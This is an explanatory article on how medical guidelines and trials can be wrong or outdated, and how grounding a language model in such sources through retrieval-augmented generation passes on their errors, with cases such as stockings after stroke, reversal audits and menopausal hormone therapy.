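# When authoritative medical sources are wrong: what grounding a language model in them does to its errors

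## What grounding means and how a source can be wrong

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, learns from a large body of text and can then answer questions without looking anything up. What it can recall this way is called parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Grounding means making the model answer from supplied documents instead of from memory alone. Developers usually do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages, often with citations.

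Medicine is an obvious place to use grounding. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinical guidelines and drug information change often, and that doctors want to see the evidence behind an answer. Grounding helps with both problems when the documents are sound, but sometimes they are not. Respected medical bodies have recommended treatments that turned out to do nothing, and a model grounded in their guidance will repeat the recommendation and cite a reputable source for it.

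### Compression stockings after stroke

People who cannot walk after a stroke are prone to deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the deep veins of the leg that can break loose, lodge in the lungs and kill. Anticoagulant drugs lower the risk but cause bleeding, some of it in the brain, and the bleeding largely cancels the benefit. Graduated compression stockings looked safer. They squeeze the ankle more tightly than the thigh, which speeds blood flow back up the leg. *Effectiveness of thigh-length graduated compression stockings* (Dennis, Cranswick and colleagues, 2009) cites a review of 17 trials in which stockings cut the odds of a clot by 63%.

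Fifteen of those 17 trials were in surgical patients. Only one was in stroke patients, and with fewer than 100 participants it was too small to be conclusive. *Clots in Legs Or sTockings after Stroke* (CLOTS Collaboration, 2006), the protocol for a larger trial, gives good reasons to doubt that the surgical result would apply to stroke patients. Surgical patients put the stockings on before the operation and lie still for a few days, whereas stroke patients get them after the paralysis has set in and may be immobile for weeks. Stockings are also supposed to help the calf muscles pump blood, and in a paralysed leg those muscles may not be pumping at all.

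National guideline panels recommended stockings anyway. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the American Heart Association advised doctors in 2005 to consider them alongside an anti-clotting drug, or for patients who could not take one. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England and Wales, drafted guidance telling hospitals to offer stroke patients thigh-length stockings or one of two compression devices. Practising doctors were less sure. The CLOTS Collaboration cites a survey of UK physicians who looked after stroke patients, in which 46% thought stockings useful, 26% thought them useless and 28% did not know.

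CLOTS 1, a randomised trial, answered the question. Dennis and colleagues enrolled 2,518 immobile stroke patients at 64 hospitals in the UK, Italy and Australia. They assigned 1,256 to thigh-length stockings plus usual care and 1,262 to usual care without stockings, largely by chance, so that the two groups would differ systematically only in treatment. Technicians who did not know which patients had worn stockings scanned everyone's legs with ultrasound after 7 to 10 days and, where practical, again at about four weeks.

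Clots at or above the knee were found in 10.0% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anywhere from 1.9 percentage points of harm to 2.9 points of benefit. The trial's steering committee had decided in advance that a benefit below 4 points would not be worthwhile. Skin breaks, ulcers, blisters and dead skin affected 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. The skin comparison is weaker than the clot comparison because the staff who collected the skin data from case notes knew who had worn stockings and may have looked harder at their legs.

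The guideline bodies responded quickly. In early 2010, NICE dropped its draft advice and told hospitals not to offer stockings after stroke. Its Scottish counterpart, SIGN, advised against them that June, according to *The results of the CLOTS trial changed National Guidelines*, a page on STARs, a training site for stroke staff. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists the episode among several hundred medical reversals, cases in which a randomised trial found an accepted practice to be no better than an earlier or lesser one.

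Suppose a hospital in 2008 had a present-day language model grounded in the national stroke guidelines of the time, and a nurse asked it how to prevent clots in a patient who could not take anticoagulants. It would have recommended stockings and cited, say, the American Heart Association. A nurse who checked the citation would have found that the document existed, came from a reputable issuer, and contained the advice, and that no later trial had yet contradicted it. The patient would still have had no protection from clots and a slightly higher chance of blisters.

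Grounding would not have caused this mistake. A model answering from memory would probably have made it too, since its training text would have contained the same guidelines. But grounding would have added a citation, which would have been a reason to stop doubting the answer.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Someone first chooses the documents. In the systems that Kim and colleagues describe, these are clinical guidelines, journal articles, textbooks and hospital protocols. Software splits each document into short passages, and a second program, the encoder, converts each passage into a long list of numbers called a vector. The encoder has been trained to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. The passages and their vectors form the index.

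When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the system compares it with those in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *d* it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system takes the *k* passages with the highest scores (Kim and colleagues used 16), pastes them into the prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer. Usually the developer has also told it to cite the passages it relied on.

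Because the score measures similarity of subject, nothing in the formula favours a true passage over a false one. NICE's draft advice to offer stockings after stroke and its final advice not to offer them cover the same subject in much the same words, so the two would probably score about equally well for a question about stockings after stroke.

### Where the error can enter

A wrong answer from such a system can start in retrieval, in the model's reading of the source, or in the source itself. Variations of the stockings case can illustrate each of these.

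Suppose the index holds the current, correct advice on stroke, but the search returns a passage about surgical patients, and the model reports that stockings prevent clots. This is a retrieval error, because the passage is accurate but answers a different question. If the search returns the right passage, with the instruction not to offer stockings, and the model omits the "not", that is a reading error. The 2008 scenario is a source error, because the search finds the right passage and the model reports it accurately, but the passage is mistaken.

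The most common automatic safeguard checks whether the cited passage supports the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. A faithfulness check catches the lost "not" but misses the surgical passage, because the answer matches what the model was given. A separate check on whether the passage fits the question might catch that error. A faithfulness check also cannot catch the source error, because the passage and the answer contain the same mistake.

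A faithfulness check can even count against a correct answer, because it measures agreement with a document rather than with the facts. Suppose a system's index still contains the 2005 stroke guidance, but its model's training data included the CLOTS results. If the model disregards the passage and advises against stockings, the advice is right but fails the check. A faithful answer is guaranteed to be correct only when the document is right.

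Some source errors are small. In their summary of CLOTS 1, Herrera-Perez and colleagues give the size of the stockings group as 1,265, but the trial report gives 1,256. Somebody seems to have swapped two digits. A model that took the figure from the summary would be faithful to a peer-reviewed article but wrong by nine patients. That error won't hurt anyone, but the same slip in a drug dose could, and a faithfulness check would pass both.

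Human evaluation does better, up to a point. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts mark a RAG system at each stage: whether the passages it retrieved were relevant, whether the model used the relevant ones, and whether the statements in its answer were true and complete. No stage checked whether the documents themselves were sound. An expert could catch a mistaken guideline only at the end, by marking a statement in the answer false, and only if the expert knew better than the guideline. In 2008, for example, few experts could have been certain that the guideline on stockings was wrong.

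The experts also agreed less on whether statements were factually correct than on whether citations matched their sources. When two of them independently matched the model's references to the retrieved passages, their agreement was 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they judged factual correctness, it was 0.51. The tasks differ in more than one way, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with how the judgments are made, since a judge can check a citation against the passage but often relies on existing beliefs to decide whether a medical claim is true.

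### What stands behind a recommendation

Medicine ranks evidence by how well a study's design guards against error, and RAG developers rely on this ranking when they choose which documents to index. Expert opinion ranks lowest. Observational studies come next. In these, researchers follow people who happened to get a treatment and people who did not, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how ill they were to begin with. Randomised trials rank higher because they remove most of that problem. Systematic reviews rank highest. They gather and appraise all the research on a question by a stated method, and are strongest when that research consists of several good randomised trials.

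A guideline is a set of instructions written by a panel that a professional society or public body convenes to read the reviews and trials. Many panels attach a level of evidence to each instruction so readers can see what supports it. SIGN's highest level is 1++, and STARs' *Results of CLOTS trial 1. Are stockings safe?* shows it beside the statement that anticoagulants have no net benefit in the first two weeks after a stroke caused by a clot.

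A system would be more useful if it showed these grades to its users. But the grades describe the studies, and a panel still has to judge whether the studies fit the patient. The evidence for stockings included a systematic review of randomised trials, which ranks near the top for strength of evidence, but most of the evidence was about people having operations. Careful grading schemes let a panel mark evidence down when the people studied differ from the patients being treated. A model that retrieves the phrase "systematic review of randomised trials" next to a recommendation can't easily tell whether the panel did so.

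### Five ways a source can mislead

The stockings advice was wrong from the start. The panels went beyond their evidence when they issued it, and the trial exposed the error. However, a second trial, CLOTS 2, found more clots with below-knee stockings than with thigh-length ones, which is odd if thigh-length stockings do nothing, unless the shorter ones do harm. The designer of a RAG system could not have caught the error by checking dates or version numbers, because nothing newer existed until 2009.

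Superseded documents are easier to deal with, in principle, because a correct version exists. In January 2010 NICE told clinicians not to regard aspirin as adequate prevention against clots in hospital patients. Its current guideline, *Recommendations*, lists aspirin alone for 14 days as one of three options after a planned knee replacement. The older guideline, *Venous thromboembolism* (2010), is still on the website of a New Zealand orthopaedic association. Its cover names the 2007 guideline it replaced, but could not mention its own replacement, which came eight years later.

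Some issuers mark their old documents as replaced, but the notice can be lost when software splits a document into passages. A copy of the National Collaborating Centre for Chronic Conditions' *Stroke* (2008) has a box at the front stating that a newer guideline replaced it in May 2019. After the split, the passages containing the recommendations don't include that box.

Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, usually for serious error or fraud. A RAG system can miss a retraction because the notice and the paper can be stored in different places. CLOTS 1 has not been retracted, but one of its copies shows how this could happen. The US National Library of Medicine commits to adding any later amendments or retractions to the version it hosts online. The University of Edinburgh's repository provides a printout of that page made in August 2013. If the journal had retracted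 the paper in 2014, anyone who indexed the printout would have a copy without the notice.

Sources can also conflict while all of them are in force. NICE's instruction on stockings after acute stroke is a flat "do not offer". An international consensus statement, *Indications for medical compression stockings in venous and lymphatic disorders*, advises against below-knee stockings as the only protection but also covers cases where a doctor is considering stockings anyway. A review of clots after bleeding in the brain, *Patients with venous thromboembolism after spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, reports that recent guidelines recommended pneumatic compression (inflatable sleeves that squeeze the legs), stockings, or both, but also reports that CLOTS 1 showed stockings alone to be ineffective. Small differences in similarity score may determine which of these sources a user hears about.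 Either at least one source is wrong for a given patient or the sources address slightly different questions, and a confident answer with a single citation hides both possibilities.

Finally, an issuer can revise a document for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Most such changes are trivial. NICE's *Update information* records that in 2018 it changed "discontinue" to "stop" in one recommendation to make the English plainer. NICE labels these edits "2010, amended 2018", and the instruction not to offer stockings after stroke has the same label. Software that used the later year would date the evidence eight years too late.

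Other revisions could matter more. NICE considers cost-effectiveness as well as whether a treatment works, so a change in a drug's price could reverse its advice even if the evidence on the drug's effects had not changed. A public body might also change its guidance under legal or political pressure. The newer version could then be less accurate, and a system built to always use the latest document would use it anyway.

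## How often accepted practices fail when trials test them

The failure of stockings after stroke might have been an exception. To find out how common such failures are, two research teams read years of leading medical journals, picked out the studies that tested treatments already in use, and counted how many treatments did no better than a simpler or older alternative.

### Two audits and their denominators

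*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, of which 981 studied a new practice and 363 tested an established one. In 146 of the 363 (40.2%), the established practice did no better than a lesser therapy, which the team called a reversal. It did better in 138 (38.0%), and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

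Randomised trials produced 76% of these 146 reversals, according to the blog Science-Based Medicine, which reproduces part of the audit's methods and results. The other 35 or so rest on weaker designs and would not count under a definition that requires a randomised trial.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues, including two people who worked on the first audit, applied that stricter definition to more journals. They covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017, so the two audits share no articles. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice and excluded 1,373 that tested new practices, meaning those doctors used only within research. Of the remaining 1,644 trials, which tested established practices, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results and 415 had negative results. The team then looked for a systematic review on each of the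 415 and dropped 19 because a review contradicted the trial, which left 396 reversals.

The article reports the 396 reversals as 13% of all randomised trials. That is correct, but the total includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which could not have produced a reversal. Excluding them gives a better measure of how often accepted practices fail: 396 of the remaining 1,644 trials, or 24%.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
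|---|---|---|
| Studies of a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 |
| Studies of an established practice | 363 | 1,644 |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 |
| Reversals as a share of all studies of a practice | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Reversals as a share of studies of established practices | 40.2% | 24.1% |

The two audits have similar failure rates across all studies of a practice, but very different rates across studies of established practices (40% in the first audit and 24% in the second). The most likely reason is that the teams drew the line between "new" and "established" in different places. The first team classed 27% of its studies as tests of an established practice, and the second classed 54%. The second team, Herrera-Perez and colleagues, counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside research, including outside the United States or for a purpose regulators had not approved.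 A rule that loose would put many trials of fairly new treatments in the established group. New treatments mostly succeed in published studies (77% did in the first audit), so adding them would lower the group's failure rate. The audits also differ in journals and study designs, so classification may not explain the whole gap, but the gap may reflect how the teams classified studies more than how often established practices fail.

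The 396 is also a count of trials rather than separate practices, although the article uses the two interchangeably. Two of the 20 examples it prints in full are trials of the same operation, coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart. The complete list probably contains more such pairs.

### Why neither figure is the share of medicine that is wrong

These percentages are not an error rate for medicine as a whole, although two of the first audit's authors read them that way. On the question of what percentage of current practice is wrong, *The reversal of cardiology practices* (Prasad and Cifu, 2013) says that "Nearly half of medical practices (46%) may be in error". The paper also gives 146 out of 363 as 46%, when it is 40%. The 46% seems to come from an earlier and much smaller count of a single year's articles, in which 16 of 35 tests of standard care were reversals.

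The sentence gets the percentage wrong and, more seriously, generalizes from practices that somebody tested to practices in general. A RAG system that retrieved it would repeat both errors.

Researchers tend to test practices that are already in doubt, because trials are expensive and it is hard to justify giving some patients less than the standard treatment unless there is real doubt that it works. Suppose doctors rely on 1,000 practices, of which 800 work and 200 are doubtful, and half of the doubtful ones are useless. If researchers test only the doubtful practices, half their trials will be reversals, although only 10% of all the practices are useless.

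This bias is weaker than it looks, because some trials have tested practices that hardly anyone doubted. Prasad and Cifu describe the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that doctors gave after a heart attack to suppress extra heartbeats. The extra beats predicted sudden death, and the drugs reliably stopped them. Cardiologists were so sure the drugs helped that many thought it unethical to risk their patients getting the placebo, and the trial recruited slowly. It found that the drugs increased deaths.

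The audits may also miss failures. Practices that nobody doubts don't get tested, and Prasad and Cifu think many of these have been handed down on very little evidence. Funding may also keep practices from being tested, because a company has little reason to retest a product that is already selling. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that industry alone paid for 9% of the trials behind the reversals they identified, while 64% were paid for only by sources outside industry. For comparison, they cite an industry share of 35% to 49% for trials registered from 2006 to 2014. Retesting is therefore left largely to public funders, who can't test everything.

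Journals then select again from the finished trials. The surgeon who wrote the *Science-Based Medicine* post noticed that new practices came out ahead in 77% of the first audit's articles on them, and established practices in only 38%. He wondered whether prestigious journals attract and prefer surprising results, such as a new drug that works or an old one that doesn't. A trial confirming that a routine treatment works is useful but less interesting to read, and may end up in a less prestigious journal that neither audit covered. The second audit's peer reviewers assumed the opposite, that publication bias keeps reversals from being published. Neither the surgeon nor the reviewers offer a measurement, and the audits can't settle the question because they include only articles published in three journals.

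Some apparent reversals will also be mistaken, because a trial can miss a real benefit by chance. Researchers usually plan a trial large enough to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for. If 100 treatments all worked as well as hoped, 10 to 20 of the trials would still miss the benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal, or if it failed to show a statistically significant advantage on an outcome such as survival or quality of life. Their list includes a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, in which women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more. This is a reversal by the audit's rules, but it is weak evidence that screening saves no lives. The stronger argument against screening, which the audit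 quotes from a later review, is that it leads to the treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

Prasad and Cifu suggest 5% as a benchmark for how low the reversal rate could be. They write that reversals would happen that often if doctors adopted a treatment only after one unbiased randomised trial with a significant result. But the 5% threshold limits how often a useless treatment produces a significant result, whether the treatment appears to help or harm. It doesn't limit the share of successful treatments that are useless. If only 10 of every 100 candidate treatments worked, and trials had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, 8 of the 10 would pass, along with about 2 of the 90 useless ones. About a fifth of the accepted treatments would then be useless, even if every trial were unbiased.

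Some of the practices that fail trials harm patients, but many are just no better than the alternative. Prasad and Cifu cite an estimate that the antiarrhythmic drugs killed 50,000 Americans. In the second audit, patients with heart failure had more complications if doctors threaded a catheter into the artery leading to the lungs (21.9% against 11.5%), and they did not live longer. By contrast, surgery for a torn meniscus in an arthritic knee improved function about as much as physical therapy did over six months, so patients who got better after the operation might have done as well without it.

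These cases also differ greatly in how many people they affect. Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 465,000 patients a year in the United States have the knee operation, but they give it the same weight in their audit as a treatment that few hospitals use. A grounded model's error rate would depend on how often people asked about each failed practice, which neither audit was designed to measure.

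### How firm the reversals are

To guard against false reversals, Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review of the same question as each trial. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%) and were inconclusive on 109 (28%). The team found no review for the other 78 (20%). The 396 exclude 19 reversals that the team dropped because reviews contradicted them, which is only about 6% of the 337 trials for which it found a review.

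That low figure is reassuring, but the check is not fully independent. A review counted as confirmation only if it included the trial in question, so part of the evidence counts twice, and a large trial can dominate a review's pooled result. Also, with only 53% confirmed, nearly half of the entries on the list rest on a trial that no review had clearly backed.

*eLife*, which published the audit, printed the peer reviewers' criticisms with the replies from Herrera-Perez and colleagues. One criticism was that the definition of a reversal might be too permissive. The reviewers would have liked proof that guidelines had recommended each practice before the trial, or at least that doctors used it widely. The team called this a fair point. They had required either a guideline or evidence of use outside research, but acknowledged that such use could range from occasional to nearly universal. To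 measure how widely each practice was used, they would have had to search insurance or hospital databases, which they planned to do later for selected practices.

Some of the printed examples support the reviewers. A consultative group supported giving vitamin A to newborn babies in Africa, but the World Health Organization had found too little evidence to make any recommendation, so a model grounded in the WHO's position would have had no mistaken recommendation to repeat. In another example, wearable activity trackers for weight loss, the case for calling the practice established is mainly that the devices had become popular.

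The reviewers also asked whether a reversal applied to a treatment as a whole or only to certain patients. Several labels need that qualification. In one trial, sertraline and mirtazapine, two common antidepressants, worked no better than a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease. That doesn't mean they fail in other people, and the audit suggests that depression in Alzheimer's may have different causes. Nicotine patches did not clearly help pregnant women stop smoking, but that result is weak evidence about anyone else. Each full entry names the patients, but an excerpt might name only the drug.

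Another criticism was that the team had not graded the trials for quality, so a small trial could count as much as a large one. The printed summary of a trial of zopiclone, a sleeping pill, lists groups of 18, 16 and 12 people. Only 28 of them were in the comparison between the pill and a placebo, far too few to rule out a useful effect. The team replied that they had relied on the systematic reviews to judge the trials, and that 147 of the 209 confirmations came from Cochrane, an international network known for careful reviews. That is a reasonable defence of the confirmed reversals, but not of the 78 that no review had covered.

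Many of the practices failed in large trials backed by a review, and none of this changes those results. But the audit works better as a list of practices to investigate than as a list of settled mistakes. Four physicians checked every entry, and the team told the reviewers that the project took 7,000 hours. Even so, a developer who indexed all 396 entries as things doctors should stop doing would add some new source errors while removing old ones.

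### Famous studies fail too

Both audits examined whether accepted practices held up. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, instead followed what happened to the claims of influential studies. He selected clinical studies published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and cited more than 1,000 times. Forty-nine of them tested a treatment or a way of preventing disease, and 45 of those reported that it worked.

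He then searched for later research on the same question that was about as large or better controlled. It contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16%) and found a much weaker effect for another 7, typically half the original size or less. It supported 20 (44%), and nobody had done a comparable study of the remaining 11. As with the audits, the result depends a good deal on whether untested claims are counted. The 14 claims that were contradicted or had weaker effects make up 31% of all 45, but 41% of the 34 that were tested.

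Highly cited articles held up no better than less cited ones. Ioannidis matched each highly cited article with a less cited one from the same journal and year, with the same type of design. Later research contradicted or weakened 10 of the 38 less cited articles that reported a benefit (26%), compared with 31% of the highly cited ones. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. This evidence does not support developers who rank documents by citation count on the theory that the field has already vetted the highly cited ones.

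Study design was a much better guide to which findings would hold up. Findings from 5 of the 6 famous studies without randomisation later failed or shrank, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Six is a small sample, but a difference this large would not easily arise by chance. Among the randomised trials, the ones that failed tended to be smaller. This fits what he later told Ipaktchian (2012), that so many established practices fail because doctors adopted many of them long ago on little or no evidence.

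Claims can also persist in the medical literature after trials contradict them. Tatsioni (2007) examined how articles continued to defend vitamin E as protection against heart disease after large randomised trials had found otherwise, and looked for the same pattern with beta-carotene for cancer and oestrogen for Alzheimer's disease. An index of journal articles would contain both the defences and the trials.

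### Hormone therapy and its partial comeback

The reversal of hormone therapy for the menopause is among the best known in medicine, and US regulators have partly revised their view of it in the past two years. Doctors first used the treatment in the 1940s to delay the effects of ageing. Herrera-Perez and colleagues recount that studies in the 1970s linked oestrogen alone to cancer of the womb lining, that doctors added a second hormone to counter the risk, and that by the 1990s hormone therapy was among the most prescribed medicines.

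Much of hormone therapy's appeal was that it supposedly protected the heart. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women, found that those on hormones had 44% less coronary artery disease. The Wilson Quarterly's *Flip-Flop Medicine* reports that millions of women were then encouraged to start. But the study had not assigned hormones at random, so the women who took them may have been healthier to begin with.

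The Women's Health Initiative tested the idea in two randomised trials of women aged 50 to 79. Investigators stopped the trial of oestrogen plus progestin in 2002 because it increased breast cancer, and the trial of oestrogen alone in 2004 because it increased strokes and did not prevent heart disease. Two related studies of women aged 65 and over reported more cases of probable dementia among those taking hormones. Ioannidis's list of highly cited research includes both the nurses' study and the combined-hormone trial, which reached opposite conclusions.

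In response, the US Food and Drug Administration began changing the labels of these drugs in 2003. The labels came to include a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. The warning covered women who took hormones for hot flushes as well as those who hoped to protect their hearts, and low-dose vaginal products as well as pills.

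That went beyond what the trials had shown. As the FDA (2025) later acknowledged, the women in the trials were 63 on average, whereas US women reach menopause at about 51 and usually seek treatment for hot flushes between 45 and 55. The trials had tested whether hormones prevent chronic disease across a wide range of ages, not whether a healthy woman of 50 with severe symptoms should avoid them. As with the stockings, sound results in one group of patients had become advice for another, but this time the mistaken advice was a warning against treatment.

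The warning may have put off many women who could have benefited. The FDA estimated that about 2 million women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription for systemic hormones (those that act on the whole body) in 2020. There were about 41 million women aged 45 to 64, and a survey the agency cites found moderate to severe hot flushes or night sweats in 34% of women of about that age. At that rate, about 14 million women would have had these symptoms, though not all of them would want hormones or could safely take them.

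In November 2025, after an expert panel and a literature review, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy. The dementia warning would also come off the rest of the label. Labels for systemic products would still cover cardiovascular disease and breast cancer outside the box, and would add advice to consider starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. Systemic oestrogen-only products would keep the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining.

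This is a narrower change than some of the publicity implied. In the FDA press release on the first new labels, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised women information "free from exaggeration or fear". But the labels of systemic products still list most of the risks, and none of the agency's listed changes brings back hormone therapy as a way to protect the heart. Consultant360 quotes the American Society of Clinical Oncology's reminder that systemic hormones remain contraindicated for people who have had breast cancer.

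The evidence for the revision is also weaker than that for the original reversal. The FDA relied largely on longer follow-up and further analyses of the same trials, including data on the women in their fifties. Chance affects the results for such subgroups more because they are smaller than the full trial. The press release states that randomised studies found lower mortality among women who started within ten years of the menopause. Herrera-Perez and colleagues quote a 2015 review that found no effect on deaths from any cause. Both could be true if only early starters benefit. *FDA Removes Most of the Boxed Warning for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2026), from the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, signals distrust of the process by putting "expert panel" in quotation marks.

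Clinical guidance has moved in the same direction as the labels. *There's New Guidance On Menopause Symptoms* (Ungar, 2026) reported late in the year on updated guidelines that highlight hormone therapy alongside non-hormonal treatments.

The FDA has changed the labels a few products at a time. Clarke (2026), in *FDA approves label changes for first batch of menopausal hormone therapy products*, lists six products whose new labels the agency approved on 12 February 2026. By then, 29 companies had submitted proposals. The agency was still working through them on 30 October, when it approved new labels for three oestrogen patches, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). For much of 2026, two similar products could therefore carry different warnings. A model asked whether hormone therapy causes dementia might have said yes or no depending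 on which label it retrieved, and either way it would have cited a label in force.

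## How long guideline recommendations last

When a trial overturns a practice, the guidelines that recommend it don't change until a panel reviews the trial and publishes a new edition. Until then, a model grounded in those guidelines will keep repeating the old advice. Several teams have measured how long recommendations last, some by comparing successive editions of a guideline and others by searching for new evidence that should have prompted a revision.

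### What became of 619 cardiology recommendations

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association jointly write many guidelines. They label their strongest recommendations "class I", meaning that doctors should give the treatment or perform the procedure. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took all 619 class I recommendations from 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 and looked for each one in the next edition. The guideline panels had kept 495 (80.0%) and replaced 57 (9.2%) with weaker or contrary advice. The researchers found no counterpart for the other 67 (10.8%).

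Reversals were very rare. According to the journal's press release, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time* (2014), 8.9% of all recommendations were downgraded and 0.3% were reversed, so the 57 comprise about 55 downgrades and 2 reversals.

Guidelines can narrow a recommendation without withdrawing it, as they did for beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. After large trials linked their use around surgery to worse outcomes, the two cardiology bodies advised against giving them routinely. According to NEJM Clinician, the two bodies still allowed doctors to consider the drugs for patients with three or more risk factors, because observational studies had suggested a benefit in people at high risk. In a Penn Medicine news release, Neuman's team blamed such episodes partly on political pressure to settle on best practices so that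 the quality of care can be measured.

Panels did not keep 20% of the 619 recommendations, a total that includes the 9.2% they downgraded or reversed. Some summaries get this main result wrong. NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014) states that 20% did not appear in the next edition and that panels downgraded or reversed 9.2%, so a reader would add the two and conclude that panels did not keep 29%. The same sentence appears in NEJM Clinician, so a model could find two reputable pages with the same error.

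The level of evidence behind a recommendation helped predict whether it would last. That level was available for 448 of the 619 recommendations, according to ACC's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time*.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Share kept (95% interval) | Odds ratio for not being kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% (83.2–95.3) | 1 (the comparison group) |
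| One randomised trial, or observational data | 81.0% (74.8–86.3) | 3.49 (1.45–8.41) |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% (65.8–80.5) | 3.14 (1.69–5.85) |

The odds here are the chance that a panel drops or weakens a recommendation divided by the chance that it keeps it. They are 26.3 to 73.7, or 0.36, for recommendations based on opinion and 9.5 to 90.5, or 0.10, for those based on several trials, so the unadjusted odds ratio is about 3.4. Neuman and colleagues adjusted for differences between guidelines, since some panels rewrote far more than others, and got 3.14. Panels dropped or weakened opinion-based recommendations 2.8 times as often as those based on several trials, so reading the odds ratio as "three times as likely" slightly overstates the difference.

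The adjustment also reverses the order that opinion and the middle group had in the raw percentages, but their intervals overlap too much to tell which is more fragile. The data do show that recommendations backed by several trials last better than the rest.

Most cardiology recommendations lack the strongest level of evidence. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, graded 76 American and European guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14% of the recommendations had the top level of evidence, and 46% rested on expert opinion alone. The proportion at the top level barely changed over that period, even though cardiology has more large trials than most specialties.

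The share of recommendations kept averaged 80%, but ranged from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another. The lowest figure is uncertain, with an interval from 1.9% to 45.4%, and is consistent with a guideline that kept 2 of only 13 class I recommendations. Still, a developer who assumed that 80% of any old guideline remained good could be badly wrong about a particular one.

### Years until half are out of date

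Comparing editions gives a loss per edition, but editions come out at irregular intervals, so researchers estimate the loss per year with survival analysis, which doctors use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. Some patients are still alive when a study ends. Leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and assuming they live forever would make it look milder. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each patient only for the time they were observed.

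For guidelines, the "death" is the date on which one becomes outdated. If *n*ᵢ valid guidelines are under observation just before a date *t*ᵢ, and *d*ᵢ of them become outdated on it, the estimated share still valid at time *t* is

S(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all dates *t*ᵢ up to *t*.

Suppose a team tracks ten guidelines. One becomes outdated after two years, so 9/10 are still valid. The team stops tracking three others after three years, while they are still valid, which leaves six. One of the six becomes outdated after four years. The estimated share of guidelines still valid at that point is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%. Simply counting two outdated guidelines out of ten would give 80%, because that assumes the three untracked guidelines were still valid in year four.

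*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) examined whether 17 guidelines from a US federal agency were still valid. The researchers surveyed the original panel members and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The researchers could not decide about the last. Using survival analysis, they estimated that 90% of guidelines were still valid at 3.6 years (interval 2.6 to 4.6) but only half at 5.8 years (5.0 to 6.6). They advised reassessing guidelines every three years.

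*Median life span of a cohort* (2014), a later study of NICE guidelines, gave similar results. It estimated that 86% of the guidelines were up to date three years after publication and that their median life was 60 months (51 to 69).

It is tempting to turn such figures into a fixed yearly rate, as with radioactive decay. Under a constant rate λ, the share still valid after *t* years would be

S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

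The American figures don't fit a model with a constant λ. If 90% of guidelines are valid at 3.6 years, λ is 0.029, and half would last nearly 24 years. If instead half are outdated at 5.8 years, λ is 0.12, and only 65% would be valid at 3.6 years. Choosing favorable values within the two intervals doesn't make the model fit. The estimates imply a loss of about 3% a year at first and about 23% a year between the two points. The NICE figures follow the same pattern, with a loss of about 5% a year for three years and then about 24% a year.

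Individual recommendations seem to age more evenly. In the protocol *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, a Spanish-led team planned to measure how long each recommendation stayed valid, from the guideline's original literature search until a journal published the first "key reference", a study that could justify an update. The team then followed 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity. It estimated that 92.0% were valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. A constant loss of about 6% a year fits those figures well.

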